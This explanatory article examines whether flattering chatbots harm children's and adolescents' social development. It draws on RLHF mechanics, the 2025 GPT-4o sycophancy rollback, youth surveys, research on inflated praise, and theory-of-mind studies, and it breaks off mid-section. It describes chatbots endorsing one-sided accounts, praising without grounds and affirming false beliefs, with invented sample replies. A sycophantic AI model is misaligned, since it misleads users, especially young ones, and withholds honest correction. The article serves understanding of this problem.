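# Sycophantic AI and the Social Development of Children and Adolescents

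## Why chatbots flatter, and what young people ask them

In AI research, sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or side with the user when the facts or the situation do not warrant it. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini show it to varying degrees. It matters for children (here, people under 13) and adolescents (13 to 17) because many of them now ask chatbots about feelings, friends and family, at the ages when people learn to understand others and tolerate disagreement. Paediatricians, psychologists and lawmakers have begun to ask whether flattery from chatbots interferes with that learning. Most direct experiments so far have been on adults.

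Suppose a 15-year-old tells an adult her best friend's secret because she thinks an adult should know. The friend finds out and stops answering her messages. That night the girl describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks which of them was right. The chatbot could assure her that she acted out of love and that a real friend would see that. Or it could acknowledge that she is hurt, then ask how her friend may have felt on finding out and whether she could have spoken to her friend first. Both replies are kind, but the first takes the girl's side after hearing only her account, and it is sycophantic if she in fact behaved badly.

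Young people ask chatbots for personal advice and reassurance. "Sometimes we use it for advice on friends or dating or whatever," one respondent wrote in the survey behind Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Fortune (2025) interviewed Bruce Perry, a 17-year-old in Arkansas who uses AI daily and has asked chatbots for advice in social situations. In OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), 15-year-old Arjun Sharda recalled being so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. The answer the asker hopes for is obvious in a question like Sharda's, and in a one-sided account of a quarrel.

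### What counts as sycophancy

The simplest kind of sycophancy concerns facts, as when a user insists on a wrong date and the chatbot gives in. Social sycophancy is the unwarranted affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. It is harder to catch because nobody can look up who was right in a quarrel. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides sycophancy slightly differently, into informational, cognitive and affective kinds. In the girl's case, a chatbot could accept her claim that the friend always overreacts (informational), endorse her judgement that she did the right thing (cognitive), or feed her anger (affective). Every sentence of such a reply might be true, which distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination, where a chatbot invents facts.

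Du and colleagues also compare chatbots with human flatterers, and several of the differences are relevant to quarrels. A human flatterer wants something and tailors the praise to one person's rank and temperament, whereas a chatbot has no such motive and flatters all its users, whatever the topic. It mostly reacts, agreeing after the user states a position or a feeling. If the user pushes back against a counter-argument, the chatbot often drops it, though the user has offered no better one.

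A chatbot's praise also reaches only the user, whereas people who flatter in a meeting or a classroom have an audience that may show its disbelief. Du and colleagues describe the result using the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of "face", the self-image a person wants others to uphold. A sycophantic chatbot protects face too well, by approving misguided choices and withholding corrections the user should have received. Their paper is conceptual and includes no measurements of this, but there is some evidence that the conversations stay private. Moore, Kelly and Dvir (2026), in *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, cite a study in which 63% of the teenagers and young adults who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it.

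### How training on ratings produces flattery

A language model first learns to continue text, from an enormous collection of human writing. That makes it fluent but not yet a good assistant, so companies add a further stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer.
2. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. It gives every answer a score.
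3. The company adjusts the chatbot, over many rounds, towards answers that score highly.

Chatbots can learn to flatter without anyone asking for it, because raters slightly favour answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined a set of human comparisons and found that raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

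Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a much larger bias in the chatbot. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that raters see 100 pairs of equally good answers, with one answer in each pair agreeing with the user, and pick the agreeable one 55 times. In the usual reward model, the odds of one answer beating another equal *e* raised to the difference between their scores, so odds of 55 to 45 imply a difference of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. In step 3 the company usually adds a penalty, weighted by β, for straying from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. With this penalty, ideal training multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving the agreeable answer over the other by *e* raised to the score difference divided by β. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is *e*², or about 7.4. A chatbot that initially gave the agreeable answer half the time would then give it about 88% of the time.

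In practice, companies also reward accuracy and penalise known faults, and they can tell raters to score flattery lower. Some agreeableness probably also comes from the text a model first learns from, since people often agree with each other in writing. Du and colleagues blame training data and design choices as well as the training objective.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users were soon posting examples of the chatbot praising absurd plans and backing rash decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update had done well in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner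 was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead. This is one company's diagnosis of its own product, but it fits the mechanism well, because OpenAI gave more weight to what users liked in the moment and the resulting model flattered them.

### What the surveys count

The surveys give very different numbers for how many young people have tried a chatbot, how many ask one for advice, and how many treat one as a friend, though headlines tend to merge the three.

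The largest survey is by the polling company Gallup, with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported its results in November. The Pew Research Center surveyed American teenagers, and *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), published in February, reports answers collected the previous autumn. Three more surveys come from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online. The first is the 2026 survey already quoted. The second is a broader study of screen habits, which *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) summarises. The third is the much-cited survey announced in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (Common Sense Media, 2025), and *72% of US teens are now using AI companions*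 (Gülen, 2025) gives its sample and dates. OPB's article covers a survey of students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity.

| Survey | Sample | Tried it | Advice or support | Company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, reported November 2026 (Gault) | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | – | 68% asked AI for advice | 33% used AI as a companion |
| Pew, September–October 2025 (McClain and colleagues) | 1,458 US teens aged 13–17 | 64% | 12% got emotional support or advice | 16% had casual conversations |
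| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 US children and teens aged 9–17 | 67%; 58% of ages 9–12 | 37% of AI users discussed feelings or personal problems | – |
| Common Sense Media, reported October 2026 (Youth AI Safety Institute) | 1,211 US children and teens aged 9–17 | Nearly half of ages 9–12; 73% by age 13 | – | – |
| Common Sense Media, April–May 2025 | 1,060 US teens aged 13–17 | 72% tried an "AI companion" | – | Half use one regularly |
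| JED Foundation, reported October 2026 (OPB) | 5,500 US students aged 9–17 | 90% | Nearly two-thirds use it for schoolwork and also for company or when distressed | Counted together with support |

The surveys roughly agree that most American teenagers and about half of 9- to 12-year-olds have tried chatbots, although the most popular services require users to be at least 13. The figures for the younger group, 58% and "nearly half", probably differ because the questions did. The October study was about free time, and many children also use AI on school devices. Having tried a chatbot is weak evidence of attachment to it. Only 11% of the teenage users in the October study, and 15% of the younger ones, said they enjoyed AI "a lot".

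Advice matters most for flattery, and the share of young people who seek it from AI ranges from 12% to 68% across surveys. Gallup's 68% covers advice on anything, and its respondents include adults up to 22. Pew's 12% is narrower and over a year old. The March 2026 figure from Common Sense Media may be the most useful for minors. It found that 37% of children who use AI, or about 32% of all those surveyed, discuss feelings or personal problems with it. Among users, the share rises from 29% at ages 9 to 12 to 48% at 16 and 17. Most do so less than once a week, with about 13% of AI users doing so weekly or more often. 40% of users have practised conversations or social skills with AI. None of these categories is specific to asking who was right in a quarrel, and "personal problems" covers much else.

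Most children also wouldn't turn to a chatbot first about feelings or personal problems. In the same survey, 56% said they would first talk to a trusted adult, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. Among those who often feel lonely, 14% chose a chatbot. Pew and Common Sense Media both reached their respondents through parents (SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026, explains the procedure for the March survey), so some children may have played down what they tell a chatbot.

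The 72% for AI companions needs the most care because the survey defined them broadly, and writers often quote the figure as though three-quarters of American teenagers had an artificial friend. According to slides by Robb, one of the survey's authors, the definition included chatting about one's day and talking through feelings but excluded homework helpers. A teenager who had once talked to ChatGPT about a bad day could count. A few months later, Pew found that only 64% of the same age group used chatbots for any purpose, and 16% for casual conversation. Differences in wording and sampling must account for much of the gap between the two surveys. CHC's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a summary of the 2025 survey, puts use for social interaction at about one teenager in three, close to Gallup's 33% for companionship.

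Most young people with an AI companion also have human friends. Around 93% of Gallup's respondents reported at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries those with AI companions were more likely to rate the relationship as medium than as high or low. Those with AI companions also reported more loneliness, as did frequent AI users in the March 2026 survey. Neither survey can show whether lonely people seek out chatbots or chatbots make people lonelier. A smaller group seems more attached. Common Sense Media found that one in four children who had discussed their feelings with AI sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do.

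### The argument in five steps

The worry that flattering chatbots could harm children's social development rests on a chain of claims, and someone can accept the early ones but doubt the later ones. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker make a version of this argument in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a May 2026 opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA Pediatrics*. They warn that teenagers who avoid vulnerable moments with other people "will lose practice" in the experiences that build social competence, though they note that research on the topic is limited. Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

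1. **Chatbots flatter.** Companies train them partly on people's approval, and they tend to take the side of whoever is typing, sometimes even when that person is in the wrong.
2. **Young people consult them about other people.** The surveys make this likely for a sizeable minority, though they do not count quarrels separately.
3. **Social skills grow through disagreement.** A friend who objects, or a brother who tells the story differently, forces a child to consider a view that she would not have reached alone. This is a claim about human development, and it would stand or fall without any chatbots.
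4. **Flattery removes or distorts that practice.** It removes practice if the child settles the matter with the chatbot and never has the awkward conversation. It distorts practice if she does go back to her friend, but surer of her case and less willing to apologise.
5. **The effect on the young is larger, or lasts longer, than the effect on adults.** It could be larger because teenagers have, as Radesky and colleagues put it, "weaker impulse control and critical thinking than adults". It could last longer because an adult who leans on a flattering chatbot already knows how to make up after a quarrel, while a 12-year-old may still be learning.

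## Telling support from flattery

How often chatbots flatter depends on what counts as flattery, and a loose definition would condemn a good deal of ordinary kindness. A reply to someone who is upset can do four different things:

- acknowledge a feeling ("That sounds as if it hurt")
- speak warmly ("I'm glad you told me")
- praise the person ("You're such a loyal friend")
- endorse the action ("You were right to block him")

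Acknowledging feelings, expressing warmth, praising and endorsing are easy to confuse because one sentence often does two or three of them at once. Only praise and endorsement make claims about the person or their actions that could be wrong. A girl who writes that she is miserable after a quarrel is the best authority on how she feels, and a reply can accept that without agreeing about who caused the quarrel. Warm phrases such as "I am always here for you", which many adolescents like, can mislead a child about what a chatbot is, but that is a different problem from flattery. A reply is sycophantic only if it gives praise or endorsement that the situation does not warrant. For example, "You were right to tell a teacher" is a correct endorsement if an older boy has been taking the child's lunch money.

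Du and colleagues draw the line elsewhere, since their category of affective sycophancy includes uncritical mirroring of emotion. In their example, a user who is furious with a colleague gets the reply "You're absolutely right to be that angry". On the four-part division, this reply does more than acknowledge a feeling, because the word "right" also passes judgment on what the colleague did. "You sound furious" would only acknowledge the feeling. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, though some of it remains. A chatbot that kept returning to how awful everything feels could deepen a teenager's despair without making a false claim, which would be harmful but hardly flattery in the usual sense.

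### A group chat, answered three ways

Suppose a 14-year-old argues with her friend Ella at lunch, and Ella laughs at her in front of other people. That evening the girl starts a group chat with all their friends except Ella, then asks a chatbot whether it was fair to leave Ella out.

A flattering reply might read: "I'm so sorry, that sounds really painful. You're such a caring person, and you deserve friends who respect you. Leaving her out was completely fair. You were just protecting yourself."

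A neutral reply would be, "People often leave someone out of a chat after an argument because they want some distance. The person left out may take it as a punishment. Whether it was fair depends on what happened and what the chat is for."

A kind but challenging reply would be: "Being laughed at in front of people hurts, and I can see why you don't want to talk to her tonight. It's good that you stopped to ask. I've only heard your side, but leaving her out doesn't sound fair to me, because it drags all your friends into an argument between the two of you. How do you think she'll feel when she finds out? You could add her back and still tell her you're upset."

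| Reply | Acknowledges the feeling | Speaks warmly | Praises her | Endorses leaving Ella out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering | Yes | Yes | Yes, without grounds | Yes, without grounds |
| Neutral | No | No | No | No |
| Kind but challenging | Yes | Yes | Yes, for asking | No |

The flattering and challenging replies respond equally well to the girl's feelings and are equally warm, so a rater scoring only empathy could not tell them apart. Both also praise her, but the challenging reply praises something she has visibly done. The neutral reply avoids sycophancy but does not help her much, because it ignores her hurt and leaves her question open. A reply can also be both cold and sycophantic, as in "Yes. Your decision was justified."

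The same endorsement could be warranted if Ella had spent a month posting cruel pictures of the girl in every chat they shared, because leaving Ella out would then be reasonable self-defence. Nobody can identify sycophancy from the words of a reply alone, so it is hard to measure across many conversations or define in a statute.

Du and colleagues predict, but do not test, that a flattering reply does more harm when it includes personal detail and less when it includes a question. "You've always been the one who holds the group together", drawn from earlier conversations, would probably persuade the girl more than a stock compliment. But even after agreeing with her, a chatbot can ask "Could there be another explanation?"

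### Harder cases

The group chat is a fairly easy case because the girl is probably in the wrong and hopes to hear that she isn't. A bullied child may not want the chatbot to agree with her. Suppose a 12-year-old writes that the girls in her class mock her every day and that it is her own fault for being annoying. Agreeing with her would be cruel, and it would also be sycophantic because the facts don't support her claim. Du and colleagues give a similar example, in which a student says that a failed exam has ruined his whole future and the chatbot replies that he is probably right. To support the bullied girl, the chatbot has to contradict her and tell her that the others are behaving badly, that being annoying would not make it her fault, and that she should talk to an adult she trusts. A chatbot that pushes back by always asking users about their own part in a conflict could seriously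 harm her.

Sometimes an adolescent's complaint is correct. Suppose a 16-year-old's parents take all the wages from his weekend job and spend them on themselves. A balanced-sounding reply such as "I'm sure they only want what's best for you" would endorse the parents without grounds and teach him to distrust a sound judgement. A chatbot should be able to agree that this is unfair. If he also plans to take the money back from his mother's purse, the chatbot can agree about the injustice without agreeing with the plan.

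But a chatbot may have no way to know whether the parents are unjust. Perhaps the boy owes them money and hasn't mentioned it. Most accounts of a quarrel leave something out, often innocently. A human friend may know both parties and hear the other version at school the next day, while a chatbot usually has only the user's text. Its advice can also depend on how the user tells the story. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* mentions research in which changing the pronouns or tone in accounts of conflicts could flip the models' advice.

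When a chatbot has heard only one side of a conflict, it can partly compensate by making its endorsement conditional ("If they've given you no reason, that's unfair") and by asking about the other side ("What did they say when you asked?"). It should not withhold judgement every time. If a child writes that her father hits her, the chatbot shouldn't wait for the father's version before telling her how to get help. How much it should hedge depends on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do.

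A shy child raises a different problem, because encouragement comes before the child has done anything to praise. A 10-year-old might want to join a game at break but be afraid to ask. "You'll be amazing, everyone will love you" is a baseless prediction that one bad lunchtime could disprove. "You could ask Tom, since he was friendly last week. It might feel awkward, and if he says no you can try someone else" also encourages him, and it stays true if Tom says no. Psychologists have tested a similar difference.

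### What inflated praise does to children

For *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!* (2014), Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues asked 240 children aged 8 to 12 at a Dutch science museum to copy a Van Gogh painting. Each child then received a handwritten note about the drawing, supposedly from a professional painter they had seen only in a video message. Some notes called the drawing "incredibly beautiful", some called it "beautiful", and some contained no praise. The children then chose which pictures to draw next, either easy ones or hard ones where they might make many mistakes but would learn a lot.

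After the inflated praise, children with lower self-esteem chose fewer hard pictures than children with higher self-esteem. After the modest praise they chose more, and without praise, self-esteem made no difference. Brummelman and colleagues think that "incredibly" sets a standard, and that children who doubt themselves avoid tasks where they might not meet it. They also checked whether the children doubted the inflated praise, but the children rated that note as sincere as the modest one.

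Compared with modest praise, inflated praise made children less inclined to choose hard pictures only if their self-esteem was more than 1.3 standard deviations below average, and more inclined if it was more than half a standard deviation above. If self-esteem follows a bell curve, inflated praise discouraged about one child in ten and encouraged about three in ten. Adults tend to give inflated praise to the children it discourages. When 712 adults wrote praise for imaginary children, 33% of their comments to children with low self-esteem were inflated, against 18% for children with high self-esteem. Parents filmed at home showed the same tendency.

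A later experiment supports the benefit of modest praise more clearly than the harm of inflated praise. In *Parental praise and children's exploration* (Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij, 2022), 202 children copied a line in virtual reality without seeing what they drew. Halfway through, a parent said "You did well!", "You did *incredibly* well!" or nothing about how the child had done. Modest praise led children with lower self-esteem to try more varied movements after a failure, and those with higher self-esteem to try less varied ones. The effects were small, and inflated praise did not encourage children with lower self-esteem in the same way.

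What an adult praises may matter as well as how strongly. Mueller and Dweck (1998), in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, gave 128 American children aged 10 to 12 a set of puzzles and told them all that they had done very well. They told some children that they must be smart, told others that they must have worked hard, and said nothing more to the rest. When asked what kind of problem they wanted next, 67% of the children praised as smart chose problems they would do well on over problems they would learn from, compared with 8% of those praised for effort. All the children then tried a much harder set and were told that they had done badly. On a third set, about as hard as the first, the children praised as smart solved on average 0.9 fewer problems out of ten than at the start, while those praised for effort solved 1.2 more. In a second experiment,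 Mueller and Dweck asked children how much they enjoyed the puzzles before any failure and found no difference between the groups.

That famous result has replicated poorly. Li and Bates tested 624 children in China across three studies, reported in *Does mindset affect children’s ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?* In the study closest to the original, scores after failure differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation between the two kinds of praise, compared with about 1.3 in the original by their estimate. The published version, *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things* (2019), reports that the smaller gap only just reached statistical significance. None of eight measures of motivation and of how children explained their failure showed an effect, and in the other two studies the type of praise made no difference to later scores.

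Dweck and her colleague David Yeager replied that the replication fell short of current standards and that its data, once corrected, support the original finding, according to the Progress Focused blog post *Growth mindset debunked?* (2020). In *What can be learned from growth mindset controversies?* (2020), they also defend the wider theory that children do better if they believe ability can grow, citing large preregistered studies. That theory could be right even if one sentence of praise does very little, and the 1998 experiment probably overstated the effect of praise by a wide margin.

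Years of praise at home might matter more than a single sentence of praise. *Origins of narcissism in children* (2015), also led by Brummelman, surveyed 565 Dutch children, aged 7 to 11 at the start, and their parents four times at six-month intervals. It measured parents' warmth separately from overvaluation, the belief that one's child is more special and more deserving than others. Parents rated statements such as "My child is a great example for other children to follow", according to Ohio State University's *How parents may help create their own little narcissists* (2015). Of the two, only overvaluation predicted later narcissism, and only warmth predicted later self-esteem.

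This is the best evidence from families that warmth and unwarranted praise have different consequences. It is observational, however, and the researchers note that genes and temperament contribute to narcissism. Other studies complicate this evidence. *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017) reported that inflated praise predicted lower self-esteem in children, based on observations of 120 Dutch parents with their children. Wetzel and Robins, who followed 674 Mexican-origin families, linked parents' hostility when a child was 12 to the child's willingness to exploit others at 14. None of the parenting behaviours they measured predicted a sense of superiority, but they did not measure overvaluation.

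### From an adult's praise to a machine's

The museum experiment comes closest to praise from a chatbot, because the painter who supposedly wrote to the children did not exist. A single written line from a stranger changed what some children chose to do next, so praise can influence children without a long relationship behind it. Du and colleagues also cite studies in which people liked a computer better for flattering them, even when they knew the praise was insincere.

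However, the children believed the painter was a human expert who had looked at their work. A child who knows that a chatbot praises everyone may discount its praise, as she might discount praise from a grandmother who calls every drawing a masterpiece. Parents' overvaluation resembles chatbot praise even less, because it is a settled belief held by people the child depends on. Brummelman and colleagues measured that belief rather than particular compliments.

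Some effects of adult praise need an audience and should be weaker in a private chat, where no classmates are listening. In *You did incredibly well!* (Schoneveld and Brummelman, 2023), children aged 10 to 13 learned that a teacher had given one pupil inflated praise and an equally successful classmate modest praise or none. They judged the pupil who received inflated praise less smart but more hardworking. Other effects could be stronger, since a chatbot can supply unlimited praise. *Praise addiction in children* describes children who kept working harder for praise even as it took more effort to get. It is unclear whether effortless praise from a chatbot would satisfy such children or make them want more.

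A larger gap is that all this research concerns drawings, puzzles and children's opinions of themselves, rather than quarrels. The experiments measured whether children took on challenges or kept trying after failure, but not whether they apologised or considered a friend's point of view. They are decent evidence that exaggerated praise can backfire for some children, but weak evidence about what happens when someone tells a child that she was right to shut a friend out.

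### Can a chatbot be warm without flattering?

Parents' warmth and overvaluation had different effects, but the two are harder to separate in language models. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, used GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, and trained the models to imitate the results. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions. The researchers asked for empathy, reassurance, an informal tone and validation of the user's feelings, but not for endorsement, and they required every fact to stay the same.

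They then gave the original and the warm models questions with checkable answers, on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models did worse on every task, by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge and 8.6 on medicine, and by 7.43 on average. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.)

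The gap was widest for messages that resemble those of an unhappy teenager:

- It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.
- It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief, and 12.1 when the message also contained emotion.
- It shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model.

Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. A summary with the same title (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) gives the example of a warm model that, when asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, might answer, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together."

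To test whether any retraining would have made the models worse, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates ended up between 13 points lower and 3 points higher than the originals'. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before and kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on knowledge. Warmth itself therefore looks like the cause of the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften or withhold the truth when they want to be kind, and that models pick up both habits together from human writing. Raters who reward warmth over correctness may strengthen the link.

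Developers can probably separate warmth from sycophancy, but it won't happen by default. The experiment used a simple method that rewarded imitation of a warm style and did nothing to protect accuracy. When the researchers instructed models to be warm instead of retraining them, accuracy losses were generally smaller and less consistent, although one model still did up to 14 points worse when users stated a false belief. Commercial developers use more elaborate training, and the models tested are now two years old. The questions were also factual, so the results apply only indirectly to quarrels. However, Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

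They propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement such as skilled therapists' replies, but they tested neither. Some evidence suggests that instructions can help. In an experiment on personal advice described by Scientific American, researchers told a chatbot to be critical of the user but still polite. Politeness falls short of warmth, however, and a 14-year-old who has just fallen out with a friend may need both warmth and criticism in the same reply.

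## How children learn to reason about other people

Social reasoning means working out what other people think, feel and intend, and judging what is fair between them and oneself. Whether children need to be contradicted depends on how they learn to do this. The 14-year-old who left Ella out of the group chat has to realise that Ella may remember the lunch differently, perhaps as a joke that went wrong. She also has to imagine how Ella will see the new chat, and weigh her own hurt against Ella's. If a chatbot then tells her that she acted fairly, she has to decide whether to believe it. These abilities develop at different ages, and some are still improving in the late teens.

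### Beliefs that differ from one's own

Psychologists call the understanding of other people's minds "theory of mind", and they usually test it in small children with a scene played by two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know Anne moved the marble. Most 3-year-olds choose the box, as though Sally knew everything they know.

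Children usually start to pass this false-belief test at about 4. *Meta-analysis of theory-of-mind development*, which combined 178 studies, found the same shift during the preschool years across countries and versions of the task. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, children understand that two people can have different desires, such as one liking broccoli and the other hating it, before they understand that two people can have different beliefs.

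In a harder test, children must say what one person thinks another person thinks. They typically pass it at 7 or 8. Such thoughts are common in quarrels ("She thinks I did it on purpose"). Children also need practice to use what they know about other people's minds in conversation. *When did you stop speaking to yourself?* compares experiments in which a speaker must describe an object so that a listener can pick it out from similar ones. Children aged 4 to 5 added the necessary adjective in 39% of trials, those aged 5 to 6 in 75%, and adults in all of them.

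### Seeing the situation as the other person sees it

In the 1970s the American psychologist Robert Selman studied perspective-taking by telling children stories with a conflict in them. In the best known, eight-year-old Holly is the best tree climber in her neighbourhood. After she falls, she promises her father that she won't climb trees any more. Then she meets a boy whose kitten is stuck in a tree, and nobody else can climb well enough to reach it. Selman asked what Holly should do, but was more interested in questions such as what her father would think if he found out. He sorted the answers into five levels. (The answers below are illustrations, not quotations from his interviews.)

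| Level | Rough age | What the child can do | How might Holly's father react? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3–6 | Does not reliably separate her own view from other people's | "He'll be happy, because he likes kittens." |
| 1 | 5–9 | Knows that people with different information think differently | "He'll be angry, unless she tells him about the kitten." |
| 2 | 7–12 | Can look at herself through someone else's eyes | "Holly knows he'll understand why she did it." |
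| 3 | 10–15 | Can view both people as an outsider would | "Anyone could see that she was torn and he was scared for her." |
| 4 | 12–adult | Considers how wider values shape each person's view | "It depends on how strictly he thinks a child should keep a promise." |

The girl needs level 2 to see the group chat from Ella's point of view, and level 3 to judge it as a mutual friend might. The age ranges for the levels are wide and overlap, and Selman could score only what children could put into words. Banerjee, Watling and Caputi (2010), in *Peer Relations and the Understanding of Faux Pas*, note that early research of this kind often left unclear exactly which skills the tasks required. But they credit this research with treating social understanding as something that grows gradually, which later research on the false-belief test tended to overlook.

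Children do not always reason at the highest level they have reached. *JOINclusion*, which describes a school game about exclusion, puts children aged 8 to 12 at levels 2 to 3. They can imagine another person's experience, but an explicit prompt still helps them. When a player fails to support a classmate, the game's narrator asks how the player would feel in the classmate's position.

Teenagers sometimes fail to use another person's viewpoint too. In the director task, participants see a set of shelves with objects in some of the slots. A cartoon man, the director, stands behind the shelves and cannot see into every slot. If he says "move the small glasses" and the smallest pair is hidden from him, the participant should move the next smallest pair. Tamnes, Overbye and colleagues (2018), in *Social Perspective Taking Is Associated With Self-Reported Prosocial Behavior*, gave this task to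 293 Norwegians aged 7 to 26. When the director's viewpoint mattered, children made more mistakes than adolescents (by 0.66 standard deviations), and adolescents made more than adults (by 0.41).

A control version had no director, and participants only had to ignore objects in slots with a grey background. Adolescents did as well as adults, so carelessness or weak self-control probably doesn't explain their extra mistakes with the director. An earlier eye-tracking study, which Tamnes and colleagues discuss, suggests that younger people take the director's perspective in the same way as adults but less often.

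Other tests also show progress during the teens. *Cognitive and affective Theory of Mind in adolescence* (Gabriel, Oberger and colleagues, 2019) tested 643 adolescents and found that those aged 15 to 18 were better than those aged 13 to 14 at inferring both thoughts and feelings. However, the connection between such tests and everyday kindness is weak. In the Norwegian study, performance on the director task explained only about 2% of the differences in how helpful and considerate participants said they were, and it was not significantly related to problems with peers.

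### Judging what is fair

Young children object to unfairness mainly when they get less. In *"I had so much it didn't seem fair"* (2011), Peter Blake and Katherine McAuliffe let one child in each pair accept or reject a division of sweets. If the child rejected it, neither child got any. Children aged 4 to 7 often rejected a division that gave the other child more but accepted one that favoured themselves, while 8-year-olds rejected both. Later research in seven societies found that children objected to getting less in all of them but to getting more in only three, so the second objection depends on culture as well as age.

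Older children also give different reasons for their judgements. In the task described in *Sociomoral Reasoning Skills during Childhood*, a child looks at photographs of a conflict, says, for instance, whether she would cheat, and explains why. The researchers score the explanation rather than the choice. Explanations at the lowest level appeal to authority and punishment, and those at the next level appeal to self-interest or exchange ("She did it to me first"). Higher-level explanations consider the relationship, then society's rules, and finally whether those rules are good. This scheme descends from Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, but the psychologist John Gibbs dropped Kohlberg's top stage because it did not appear consistently across cultures, according to *Sociomoral Reasoning in Adults with ADHD*.

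In the group chat, the girl can easily fall into reasoning by exchange, concluding that because Ella humiliated her, it is fair to exclude Ella. A chatbot that endorses this reasoning gives her no cause to look for a better argument.

### What kind of feedback teaches children

Living among other people does not seem to be enough to learn to reason about what they believe. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, tested deaf adults who had grown up with little or no access to a language. These adults had at least 25 years of life experience and could work out what another person could see, but they showed only limited understanding of false beliefs.

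A new sign language in Nicaragua let researchers study how language helps people understand what others think. Some deaf signers had learned an early, simpler form, while others used a richer form with signs for "know" and "think". In the test, as Scientific American describes it, signers saw pictures of a boy storing a toy under a bed and leaving the room before another boy moved it, then chose the picture that finished the story. Signers of the richer form more often chose the one where the first boy looked under the bed. *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009) reports the study, which followed the signers for two years. Those who at first lacked words for mental states did better after learning more of them. These are extreme cases of language deprivation, but they suggest that children need people to put thoughts into words, and don't learn enough by watching.

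Children also learn from wrong predictions, though usually not from just one. In *Theories of Mind in Transition* (2006), Jennifer Amsterlaw and Henry Wellman had preschoolers who failed false-belief tests repeatedly predict what a character would do, see what the character actually did, and try to explain it. After several weeks, these children had improved more than children without this practice. A child who expects Sally to go to the box but sees her go to the basket has a reason to think about why, as does a teenager who expects a friend to laugh at a joke but sees her leave the table.

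Many experiments have tried to teach theory of mind directly, usually through stories and conversation. Across 45 experiments with 1,529 children, with an average age of about 5, training raised scores by roughly three quarters of a standard deviation compared with control activities. Training also works at school age. *Mentalization-based interventions in schools for enhancing socio-emotional competencies and positive behaviour* describes a programme in which teachers led four sessions for children aged 8 to 9, who read short stories and discussed what the characters were thinking. The trained children finished 0.79 standard deviations ahead of a control group and were still ahead two months later. In a similar experiment with 91 children aged 9 to 10, the control group also had discussions, but about physical events. The trained children still gained more, so the benefit came specifically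 from talking about minds.

Some of the reported effects are too large to take at face value. Roheger, Hranovska and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of social cognition training success*, calculated an average gain of 2.71 standard deviations for ages 7 to 9, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 5.71. Several programmes also tested children on stories much like those they had practised on. Roheger and colleagues call for more research on whether the gains carry over to other social skills. In one study described in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, training deaf adolescents improved subjective measures of their social and emotional functioning but not their scores on objective tests of theory of mind.

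The evidence on what children learn from each other is only correlational. Banerjee and colleagues followed 210 English children, aged about 6 or 9 at the start, for two years. Each year the children heard stories about a faux pas, such as a child calling a painting awful without knowing that the listener had painted it. They had to recognise that the speaker had blundered and had hurt the listener without meaning to. They also named classmates they would and wouldn't like to play with.

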